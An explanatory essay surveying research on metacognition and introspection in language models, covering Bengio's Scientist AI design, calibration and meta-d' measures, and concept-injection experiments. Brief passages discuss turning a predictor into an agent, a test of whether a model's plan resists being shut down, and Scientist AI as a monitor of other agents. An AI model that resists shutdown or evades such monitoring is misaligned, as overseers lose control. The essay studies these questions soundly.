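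The plan has two main parts. A world model proposes theories of what causes what, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. In simplified notation:

*P*(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length) × *P*(data | theory)

*P*(answer | question, data) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(answer | question, theory)

A theory's length is the number of bits needed to state it, so a theory that is 10 bits shorter than another starts out about 1,000 times as probable. The second line averages over theories in the same way that the Bayesian prediction for a coin averages over the coin's possible biases.

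Unlike a language model, which only has to predict text, Scientist AI would distinguish the probability that a statement is true from the probability that someone would write it. If a company writes on its website that its product is safe, the reason could be that the product is safe or that the company wants to sell it.

Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI won't develop goals, partly because its training objective has a single best solution. A system that reached this solution would, like the perfect predictor, have no freedom to choose answers for their effects. The objective also wouldn't depend on what happens in the real world, and the system would have no lasting memory with which to pursue a plan. Its predictions could still influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To avoid this, users could ask how probable an event would be in an imagined world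 where Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

Scientist AI would monitor itself, which makes the design particularly relevant to the claim that self-monitoring requires agency. Its inference machine would be a neural network whose answers only approximate the correct probabilities, so Bengio and colleagues want it to learn how reliable its answers are. They distinguish uncertainty caused by too little data from "computational uncertainty", which further computation can reduce. The system might estimate that an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, but that the true figure could be 8% given its own margin of error. A cautious operator would then block the action.

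In the Scientist AI proposal, the system could also spend more time on a question, generating explanations that make its answer less uncertain. If it used its estimate of its own error to decide when to do this, it would have both monitoring and control. A working version would have metacognition without agency in the fuller sense, which would refute strict versions of the claim that self-monitoring leads to agency. Scientist AI is still a design, so it shows only that some leading researchers consider this combination possible.

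Bengio and colleagues themselves raise many of the reasons for doubt. A finite network will only approximate the single best solution, and they accept that this leaves room for unexpected behaviour. The system could also miss good theories, because it can't try every one. Researchers had tested the relevant methods only on theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading ones, and had not yet shown that the methods would scale.

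A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having a program carry out each answer, and including the results in the next question. Another copy of Scientist AI could refuse questions that seem too dangerous, but Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

If Gwern is right that agents will beat tools, people might prefer agents even if Scientist AI worked perfectly. Bengio and colleagues expect some developers to build agents anyway, and propose using Scientist AI to check the agents' actions. They also think it could design experiments for people to run. In the password example, it could recommend offering the $5, but someone else would have to decide to pay.

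In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to pursue this approach, announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. This should help with the problem of scale, but only tests of trained systems can show whether a large version would stay free of goals.

### Agency from training and software

The sceptic's argument was about models that learn only to predict, but most models that people now use as agents have had further training. Bengio and colleagues say the leading AI companies are focusing on systems that can plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. In reinforcement learning, a model's choices affect what it encounters next, so training can reward it for steering, as in the case where the network wrote its own shopping lists. Developers have also built software specifically for this kind of training,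 such as DSec (Huang and colleagues, 2026), an infrastructure for training agents at scale in isolated computing environments called sandboxes.

Some observers think the order of training matters. In the 2023 thread, one reader suggested that pre-training creates a simulator, and that training on human feedback then brings out a dominant personality. 307th similarly writes in *307th's Shortform* that language models understand language and human values after pre-training, before they form strong agentic drives. These impressions are informal but fit what the loss functions reward.

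The harness also contributes to what the system does, and it is easy to credit the model with all of it. In Davis's dialogue, GPT-4 plays an obedient assistant and agrees to let the user shut it down. A reader objected that this shows only what a character would say. A user can shut down a model by stopping the program, without needing the model's agreement.

The same reader described a better test. The tester puts the model in a harness that turns its text into actions, gives it a goal, and pauses it partway through. The tester then inserts an observation that the user is trying to shut the model down, lets it continue, and checks whether its plan allows the shutdown. If it did, the reader would count that as evidence about the combined system, not about language models in general, and evidence of agency should be limited in the same way.

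Today's agents are therefore weak evidence that scale alone produces agency. How much they should change anyone's mind depends on this ratio:

*P*(agents today | scale alone produces agency) / *P*(agents today | scale alone does not)

Developers wanted agents and had ways to train them, so we would expect to see agents whether or not the idea is true, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If it were 1.1, someone who had given the idea a 30% chance should now give it 32%. That developers trained their agents isn't much evidence against the idea either, because they didn't wait to find out what larger base models would do without such training.

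Scale could still be necessary for capable agents. A small model may gain little from training on long tasks because it doesn't know enough to complete any of them, while a large one may already be able to plan and lack only a goal. The sceptic accepted something like this, and expected that GPT-4 could suggest plans for getting the password if someone described the situation to it. In that case, much of the ability would come from pre-training, and the goals would come from later training and the harness.

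Separating these causes requires comparing base models of different sizes, with the same harness and no assigned goal. If the larger models kept pursuing the same outcome across unrelated prompts and the smaller ones did not, that would be evidence that scale produces agency. This test is getting harder to run because newer base models may have trained on text that AI agents wrote, and could have learned to imitate agents by predicting it.

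## What counts as metacognition in a neural network

Researchers' criteria for metacognition range from matching confidence to accuracy, which a very simple program can do, to registering and acting on one's own internal states. A network that stops reasoning when its confidence is high meets some of these criteria but not others. The same is true of a base model that spreads its probability over several continuations because it can't determine which is right.

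In their July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues deliberately cover both loose and strict uses of "metacognition". In one of the works they review, "metacognitive confidence" means a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. In another, "meta-reflection" is the ability to keep performing well by changing strategy when a task's constraints change. Elsewhere, "meta-reasoning" describes models that follow an instruction to check a solution and find the faulty steps. The survey also includes metacognitive methods for detecting sarcasm, and prompts that simply tell a model it has good metacognition.

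Many of these methods don't require self-monitoring, since a model can check a stranger's solution for faulty steps just as it checks its own.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence and calculates

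ECE = Σ (*n*₉/*N*) × |share of right answers in group *g* − average confidence in group *g*|

where *n*₉ is the number of answers in group *g* and *N* is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and reports 70% confidence in every answer. All its answers fall into one group with zero calibration error, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence ratings don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, and anyone who knew its average score could produce the same ratings.

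*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) contrasts two models. The first is well calibrated, but its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The second is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence in its right answers and 60% in its wrong ones. It is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.16, yet its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Good calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to know when it is wrong.

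### Sensitivity and efficiency

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives its three right answers confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and its two wrong answers 70% and 50%, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance.

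Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that this measure also depends on how good a model is at the task. The evidence a model uses to reach an answer is also evidence about whether the answer is right, so a model with better evidence tends to have more informative confidence, even if it is no better at assessing itself. They recommend a method from psychology that corrects for this.

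The method is for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. It assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, which follows one bell curve for positive sentences and another for negative ones. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, *F* is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive, and z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If *H* is 84% and *F* is 16%, *d*′ is about 2.

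Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answers, so if a model's meta-*d*′ is lower than its *d*′, some of the evidence behind the model's answers did not inform its confidence. The M-ratio, meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′, measures how efficiently the model's confidence ratings use that evidence. The table compares two imaginary models that don't favour either answer.

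| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 84% | 69% |
| *d*′ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Meta-*d*′ | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| M-ratio | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AUROC if the M-ratio were 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The stronger model's confidence is a slightly better guide to which answers to trust, but the weaker model makes much better use of its evidence. Servajean and Servajean found a real case of this kind, in which one language model had the higher AUROC on one task and another had the higher M-ratio on a different task.

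A high M-ratio doesn't show that a model monitors itself. We would expect a ratio of 1 if confidence reflected only the strength of the evidence behind the answer, which is first-order uncertainty. Suppose the program that predicts coin flips by keeping two counts correctly estimates a 90% chance of heads for half its coins and a 60% chance for the other half. If it always predicts heads, it is right 75% of the time, with perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.70, even though it has no information about itself.

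A ratio above 1 would be more interesting because, as Liu and colleagues explain, confidence would then reflect more information than the answer did. For example, someone may realise just after answering that they misread the question. Even this has a first-order explanation, because the system may gather more evidence about the task between answering and rating its confidence.

Meta-*d*′ is also hard to apply to open-ended questions. "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" doesn't offer two answers for *d*′ to distinguish. Cacioli explains that using "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives forces the M-ratio close to 1, because *d*′ and meta-*d*′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Cacioli instead measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether it is right, as a fraction of that uncertainty:

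*I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

This is 0 for the model that always says "70%" and 1 if confidence reveals every error.

Even a better formula depends on marking the answers correctly. Earlier versions of Cacioli's paper reported that less accurate models had more efficient confidence. Cacioli withdrew this finding after discovering that the automatic scorer often missed right answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's right answers. The M-ratio results that Liu and colleagues cite come from an earlier version of the paper, so they are unreliable too.

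Sensitivity can also come from something other than detecting errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They compared the models' trained confidence with their accuracy and with their output consistency:

consistency = 1 − *H*(*p*) / log *M*

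where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the *M* options. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option out of four, and 1% on each of the others, has a consistency of 0.88 but an accuracy of only 0.01.

The models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on less similar questions it followed how consistently they gave the same answer. As a result, they were often confident when they reliably chose the same wrong answer. Yax and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not teach models to detect their confident errors in general. Consistency is a fact about the model, so following it is arguably a basic form of self-monitoring. But consistency is also close to the strength of belief that Carruthers uses to explain animals' choices without metacognition.

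### Lindsey's four criteria

Confidence scores alone don't show what the confidence is based on. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter conditions. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, says that a model demonstrates introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true. A model that claims to know something it doesn't know fails this.
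- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because of its training is right, but it may not have inspected anything.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, without going through the model's own output. A model that notices it has mentioned bread in its last five replies has learned only what any reader could.
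- Metacognitive representation: the network registers the state as a state of its own before describing it.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to say "love", then ask it what it is thinking about. It might begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a usual way to answer, and finish with "love" because the stimulation had made that word more probable. The sentence would be true, grounded and internal, but the network would not have registered anything about its thoughts beforehand.

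Lindsey uses concept injection, adding the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's internal state and then asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought. To answer yes, the model has to do more than say the word that the injection made more probable. Lindsey acknowledges that this gives only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

Comsa and Shanahan's definition of introspection requires a self-report to be accurate and to have the right causal connection to the internal state, which would allow a model to introspect by reading its own transcript. Song and colleagues require a process that gives the system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. Lindsey prefers this second definition because it captures the idea of privileged access.

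The four criteria apply to descriptions in words, but Lindsey notes that a system could introspect without reporting it, as some animals may. The arguments about learning and agency also don't depend on reports. The most important criterion for those arguments is metacognitive representation, which is close to Nelson and Narens' requirement that the meta-level contain a model of the object level. A confidence rating can fail this criterion even if it is accurate and internal, because the network may only be translating the probability of its answer into words.

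### Control

In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) count monitoring as metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. By this standard, an internal signal that researchers can read but the network cannot use would not qualify.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* tests control by having a model decide, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. The main score is

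withdraw delta = *P*(withdraw | wrong) − *P*(withdraw | right)

A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones scores 40 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. A model that withdraws every answer scores zero, even if it seems cautious, because both rates are 100%.

Another part of the battery tests control before the model answers. The model gets full credit for a right answer without help, half credit for a right answer with a hint, and a quarter credit for declining. If it has a 20% chance of being right without help, it should decline unless the hint would raise that chance above 50%.

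Servajean and Servajean tested control by telling models that one of the two possible answers would have especially bad consequences if it was wrong. The models mostly needed stronger evidence before giving that answer.

These tests show that a model's choices depend on how likely it is to be right, but not that it monitors itself. A program that tallies coin flips and compares payoffs also takes fewer risks when it is less certain. A better test would change the internal signal but keep the question and payoffs the same. If the model then withdrew an answer it would otherwise have kept, the signal would be controlling its behaviour. Researchers would still have to show that the signal was about the model's own processing.

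Control can also occur without much monitoring. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Lindsey cautions that this may not require introspective awareness, since an instruction can direct a model's attention to a word without the model registering that it is thinking about it.

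### How a transformer could read its own states

A transformer's later computations can use the results of earlier ones, although it has no separate component for monitoring the rest of the network. At each token position, each layer adds its output to a running set of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. If earlier layers have retrieved two conflicting dates for a battle, a later layer could detect the conflict and reduce the probability of both.

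A transformer keeps activations from the tokens it has already processed, and attention lets later positions use them. When a user asks how sure the model is, it can use what it computed while answering. But information moves only upwards through the layers, so the tenth layer at a new position can't use what the fiftieth layer computed at an earlier one.

Written reasoning gets around this limit. The model can write "these dates conflict", and the network then processes that sentence from the bottom layer. This lets the results of one pass guide another, and a harness can save them as notes. Written reasoning fails Lindsey's internality criterion if the model learns about its state only from the text, because any reader could do the same. However, something inside the network has to make the model write the sentence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*,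 make this point about models that backtrack while reasoning.

Kumaran and colleagues also found evidence that a model can store an assessment of its answer and retrieve it through attention. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, trivia questions together with the answers it had produced earlier, and had it rate its confidence. The model might have computed its confidence only when it reached the place for the rating, or it might have done so just after the answer, before anything in the prompt indicated that a rating would follow.

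The researchers altered the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, and the model's confidence rating changed. This worked best around layers 21 to 25, whereas altering the position just before the rating worked best around layers 30 to 35. When they moved line-break activations from low-confidence questions into high-confidence ones, the ratings fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised the ratings. They also blocked attention between positions, and the results suggested that the rating came from information stored at the line break and not from processing the question and answer again.

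The stored activations also predicted the model's ratings better than the probabilities of its answer tokens alone did. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than just judging how easily it produced the answer. Restoring or removing the information at the line break had only partial effects, so the model may also produce the rating in other ways.

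This is good evidence of grounding and internality, but it is less clear that the model was monitoring itself. The answer was already in the prompt, and a transformer computes the same activations for the same text whether it wrote the text or someone else did, so the model would presumably have rated an identical answer from someone else the same way. The experiment shows that the network assesses answers and stores the result, but not that it registers how it arrived at them.

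### The objection from next-token prediction

Some researchers hold that a system that predicts one token at a time has no real cognition, and so no metacognition. According to Liu and colleagues, these researchers see apparent self-monitoring as a by-product of copying complex patterns from the training data, so that a language model writes "I'm not sure, but" because people do.

The point about single tokens is weak because it describes the model's output but little of the computation behind it. A person also speaks one word at a time. In the Gemma experiment, the network held information about its answer before it output anything about its confidence, and it used this information several tokens later.

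Models may be copying human language when they describe themselves. This is a good reason to distrust their self-reports, but copying can't explain every possible result. A model can learn from training text how people express doubt, but the text doesn't specify which activations the model will have when it answers a new question. If changing those activations reliably changes the model's report to match, the model is using its own states, even if it learned the wording from people.

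The architecture still limits self-monitoring. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information can return from the top layers to the bottom ones only through the text the model generates. Lindsey suggests that the simplest explanation of the introspection results is a collection of narrow, task-specific mechanisms, with no general ability to inspect the network's internal states.

If the objection is right, base models that learn from examples are counterexamples to the claim that learning to learn requires metacognition. The claim that metacognition leads to agency could still be true, but nobody could test it on transformers.

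### Which criteria the arguments need

A system that improves its own learning method or decides when to stop thinking needs more than good confidence scores, but it does not have to describe itself in words. None of the criteria requires a goal in the world, so a system could meet all of them without having agency in the fuller sense.

| Criterion | Learning to learn requires self-monitoring | Self-monitoring is, requires or scales to agency |
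|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Not needed, since a biased signal can still show which method works better | Helpful, since an overconfident system stops thinking too early |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | Needed, but for progress in learning more than for single answers | Needed, to tell when more thinking is worthwhile |
| High M-ratio | Not needed | Not needed |
| Accurate description in words | Not needed | Not needed |
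| Grounding | Needed, since the signal must depend on how the learning is going | Needed, since the signal must depend on the system's own processing |
| Internality | Needed only if the claim is about the network without its training algorithm or notes | Not needed, since an agent can monitor itself by reading its own notes |
| Metacognitive representation | Needed, or a program that counts coin flips might qualify | Needed, since the system must estimate what its own computation would achieve |
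| Control | Needed, to change how the system learns | Needed, since a monitor that never affects behaviour chooses nothing |

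## Whether transformers detect their own internal states, and which training stage produces this

If researchers alter a network's activations and leave its input unchanged, any change in its answer must come from the altered activations. This lets them test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states. Several groups have found that language models can sometimes detect when their activations have been altered. Whether this ability seems to come from pre-training or post-training depends a good deal on how researchers question the model.

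### Concept injection

Suppose the concept is bread. The researchers run the model on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer. They do the same with many other words and subtract the average of those activations from the bread activations. The difference, *v*, roughly represents what is particular to bread.

They then start a new conversation, explain that an experimenter can inject thoughts into the model, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. While the network processes the question, they add the pattern to its activations:

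*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the usual activation and α is the strength of the injection. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. Finally, the researchers ask the same question without injecting anything. A model that always answered yes would detect every injection, so the useful measure is

discrimination = *P*(yes | injection) − *P*(yes | no injection)

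Lindsey used this method on nine Claude models, up to Opus 4.1. In one trial, the injected pattern came from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at the start of its answer, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and some other models did so less often. Lindsey warns that the models usually failed, and that they may have made up further details, such as the thought feeling "overly intense".

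Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-monitoring in ordinary use. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own.

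In Lindsey's test of control, promising models a reward for thinking about a word had a similar effect to telling them to think about it. Even when told not to think about the word, the models represented it more strongly than normal. All the models showed some control, whatever their capability, but their ability to detect injections varied a lot. Control on request therefore doesn't seem to depend on being good at monitoring.

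Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, which suggests that introspection improves with general ability. But post-training also affected the results. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions with the same base model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better.

### Saying yes for another reason

An injection might push the model towards answering "yes" to any question. Control trials without an injection can't rule this out, because they lack that push. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) compared the detection question with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a general shift towards "yes" entirely explained the effect of injection on the detection question. They note that much larger models may not have this problem.

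Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used a larger model to test whether detection is only a push in a "yes" direction. If it were, reversing the injection should push towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, injected the difference between the two, and then injected the same difference with its sign flipped. The model detected both versions in 23.3% of pairs, so a general push towards "yes" can't be the whole explanation, though it may still contribute.

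### Which training stage produces detection

Macar and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers were no use for telling whether a thought had been injected. With the same settings, the post-trained version detected about 39% of injections and never claimed to detect one that wasn't there. It did best in its usual role as an assistant, and prompts that asked for a story caused false reports.

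To find out which part of post-training was responsible, they turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published its weights from several stages of training. After pre-training came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and lowers

loss = −log σ(β[log *r*(preferred) − log *r*(rejected)])

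where *r* is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen earlier copy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The base model and the supervised model both made many false reports. After DPO these almost disappeared, while the model still detected some injections. Discrimination rose from −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8 after DPO. The negative figure means that the supervised model claimed detection less often with an injection than without one, perhaps because the injection disrupted its answers.

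Macar and colleagues then trained the supervised model on 5,000 preference pairs with DPO, which raised discrimination to 14.4 points, or 12.8 without the frozen copy. Training the supervised model to imitate only the preferred answers left discrimination at −13.5. DPO applied directly to the base model gave 8.4, so supervised fine-tuning wasn't necessary. Discrimination seems to depend on the comparison between good and bad answers, though it is unclear why. Preference pairs from any one subject area in the training data were enough to produce some discrimination.

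### How the network produces the report

In the post-trained Gemma, Macar and colleagues traced detection through two stages. They used a separately trained approximation of the network that splits its activity into features, each responding to a particular pattern. In the layers just after the injection, hundreds of thousands of features, which they call evidence carriers, each respond to a change in some direction. Some are specific to a concept, such as those for geological terms when the injected concept is granite, and others are more general. Later features, called gates, push the answer towards "No", so the model denies by default that it detects anything. When an injection succeeds, the evidence carriers suppress the gates and the model stops denying it.

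When the researchers set the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported one up to 25.1% of the time. The most important gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training built at least part of the mechanism. Naming the concept depended on largely different processes in later layers.

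Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar division in three post-trained models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and had the model give the position or answer "none". The models chose the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. A small group of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position.

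The researchers then combined the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually reported the position from the run that supplied the later heads' outputs. When the researchers reset the first group to its state without an injection, the model mostly stopped reporting a position, even though the later heads still carried the information. A network can therefore hold information about a change to its own state and still output "none".

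Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability it creates. When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% at a low injection strength, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. This change may only have lowered the model's threshold for reporting an injection, without making it more sensitive. The rates after the change correspond to a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.8. A model with the same sensitivity but a stricter threshold, detecting only 10.8% of injections, would make a false report in about 0.1% of trials, which is rare enough that an experiment could record none.

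### Noticing a change without identifying it

A model may reliably detect that a concept was injected and still have very little information about which one. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 75% of the time. A model that could inspect the injected concept should at least make related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread".

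Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They think models name the right concept mainly because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. In another experiment, they put the concept's name in the model's earlier reply. This improved the model's ability to name the concept more than its ability to detect the injection, which also suggests that detection and naming are separate processes.

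Lederman and Mahowald's control questions are also a reason for caution about detection. At many layers, the injected Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald still think some of the effect is real.

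*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a model can detect a concept injected into its activations even when its answer barely shows it. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then asked whether it had detected one, so the model could answer correctly only by using activations stored from that earlier part. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% without an injection. But when the researchers translated each layer's activations into word probabilities, the probability of "yes" in injected trials came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, at least with some prompts. That probability then fell in the last two or three layers.

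The model showed much of this ability when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but was only 0.8% without one. The model was also asked to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, the answer read from a late layer was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but it was never "cats" or "bread". The answers carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept was injected, out of a possible 3.17.

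These results are evidence against the view that models detect an anomaly but none of its content. However, choosing from a list is easier than naming a concept freely, and the injection could make the right word more probable without the model detecting the concept as a thought of its own. The document's effect also varied between models, and in Llama-3.3-70B it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The two studies suggest that models often contain more information about an injection than they report, but that detecting a change and identifying what changed are separate abilities.

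*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions whether the models are detecting changes to their internal states. The researchers added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed the ordinary test, often reported an injection here too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual.

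But a system can monitor an unusual state even if it mistakes the source. Someone can notice that they are confused without knowing whether the cause is poor sleep or a badly written book. Singh and colleagues accept this. Their deeper objection is that a simple rule could report an alteration whenever activations became unusually large, without anything in the system representing those activations as its own state. The two-stage circuit in Gemma is more complicated than this rule, but Macar and colleagues don't show that it contains such a representation.

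### Learning about internal states from examples

Neurofeedback gives people live readings of their bodily or brain activity so they can learn to regulate it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea in *Language models are capable of metacognitive monitoring and control of their internal activations*. As Singh and colleagues describe the study, a model read short first-person accounts, some of which described unethical actions. The researchers measured its activations along a chosen direction and labelled each account by whether the value was high or low. They then gave the model labelled examples in a new prompt, and it predicted the labels of new accounts better than chance. It could also shift its activations along the direction to some extent when told to.

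This would be in-context learning about the model's own states, so it bears on whether learning to learn involves self-monitoring. But Singh and colleagues found that the model could learn the labels from the text alone. One direction separated ethical accounts from unethical ones, so the model only had to work out that the labels were about ethics. When they made the direction arbitrary by shuffling the ethics labels used to find it, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label. For other directions, a simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model or better. The control result has a similar explanation, because a model that can follow instructions about content will change its activations in the process.

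*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. While a model read a sentence, the researchers either set some of its activations to zero at random (dropout) or added random noise to them. They gave the model a few sentences labelled "dropout" or "noise" and had it classify another. The words in the sentences didn't indicate which label was correct. Most of the eight models improved with more examples, and three averaged more than 75% accuracy.

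In-context learning can therefore use information about the network's own processing. This makes a link between learning to learn and self-monitoring more plausible, but it doesn't show that learning to learn requires self-monitoring. The models needed this information because the task was about their activations, which isn't true of tasks like translating a sentence or predicting a coin flip.

### What base models can do

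Fornasiere and colleagues also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found that detection appeared after DPO. They presented two sentences, disturbed the model's processing of one, and asked which it was, rather than asking only whether something had changed. The base model could already identify the disturbed sentence. The table compares the results.

| Training stage | Reports an injected concept | Picks the disturbed sentence out of two | Says whether a single sentence was disturbed |
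|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Many false reports, no discrimination | Almost always, if only the two valid answers count | At chance |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Many false reports, no accurate discrimination | Over 95% at best | Says yes more often as the disturbance gets stronger |
| DPO | Detects some injections, almost no false reports | Over 95% at best | Says yes less often, but is equally sensitive |

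In control tests, models still correctly answered questions about the sentences' topics when the answer was the undisturbed sentence, so the disturbance did not simply draw them to the disturbed one. Most models also did not simply choose the less probable sentence.

For the last column, Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO changed how much evidence OLMo needed before saying yes, not how well it could tell a changed state from an unchanged one. This can't fully explain the first column. If a model can't tell the two apart, changing its threshold changes its hits and false reports together, so DPO must also have improved the connection between the injected state and the answer. The studies used different disturbances and questions, and may both be right. OLMo gained the ability to locate a change during pre-training, then learned to say reliably whether there had been one during post-training.

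In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) followed this through pre-training in the closely related OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine sentences and added a pattern to its activations for one of them. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the model's activations at the point where it would answer.

| Stage of pre-training | Probe finds the sentence | Model names the sentence |
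|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1%, equal to chance |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe scored 37.2% on a network with random weights, which is still better than chance. The change leaves a trace because attention carries information from one position to the next. An untrained network doesn't monitor itself, so finding information in a network's activations isn't enough to show self-monitoring. Pre-training adds the ability to use the trace in an answer.

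A base model can also seem to lack this ability because of how researchers test it. When Rubin and colleagues made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's score fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. If a base model, including the base version of Gemma, fails under one setting, that is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect a change.

Models that can locate a disturbance may not be able to identify states that matter more to their behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain state" that changed what a model did and remained readable in its activations. The model reported the state no more often than matched controls, with one exception, an excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error.

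### Size and training

Direct training can also make a small model detect injections. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), Fonseca Rivera trained DeepSeek-7B to report 40 concepts injected at a single token, then tested it on 20 others. Before training, the model detected and named the concept in 0.4% of trials. Afterwards it succeeded in 70% across all injection strengths and 85% at the best one, with no false reports in 60 control trials. Opus 4.1 succeeded in only 20%, but on a different test and without training for the task. Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim that the model represents its own states as such. It may have learned to recognise a kind of pattern in its activations and translate it into a word.

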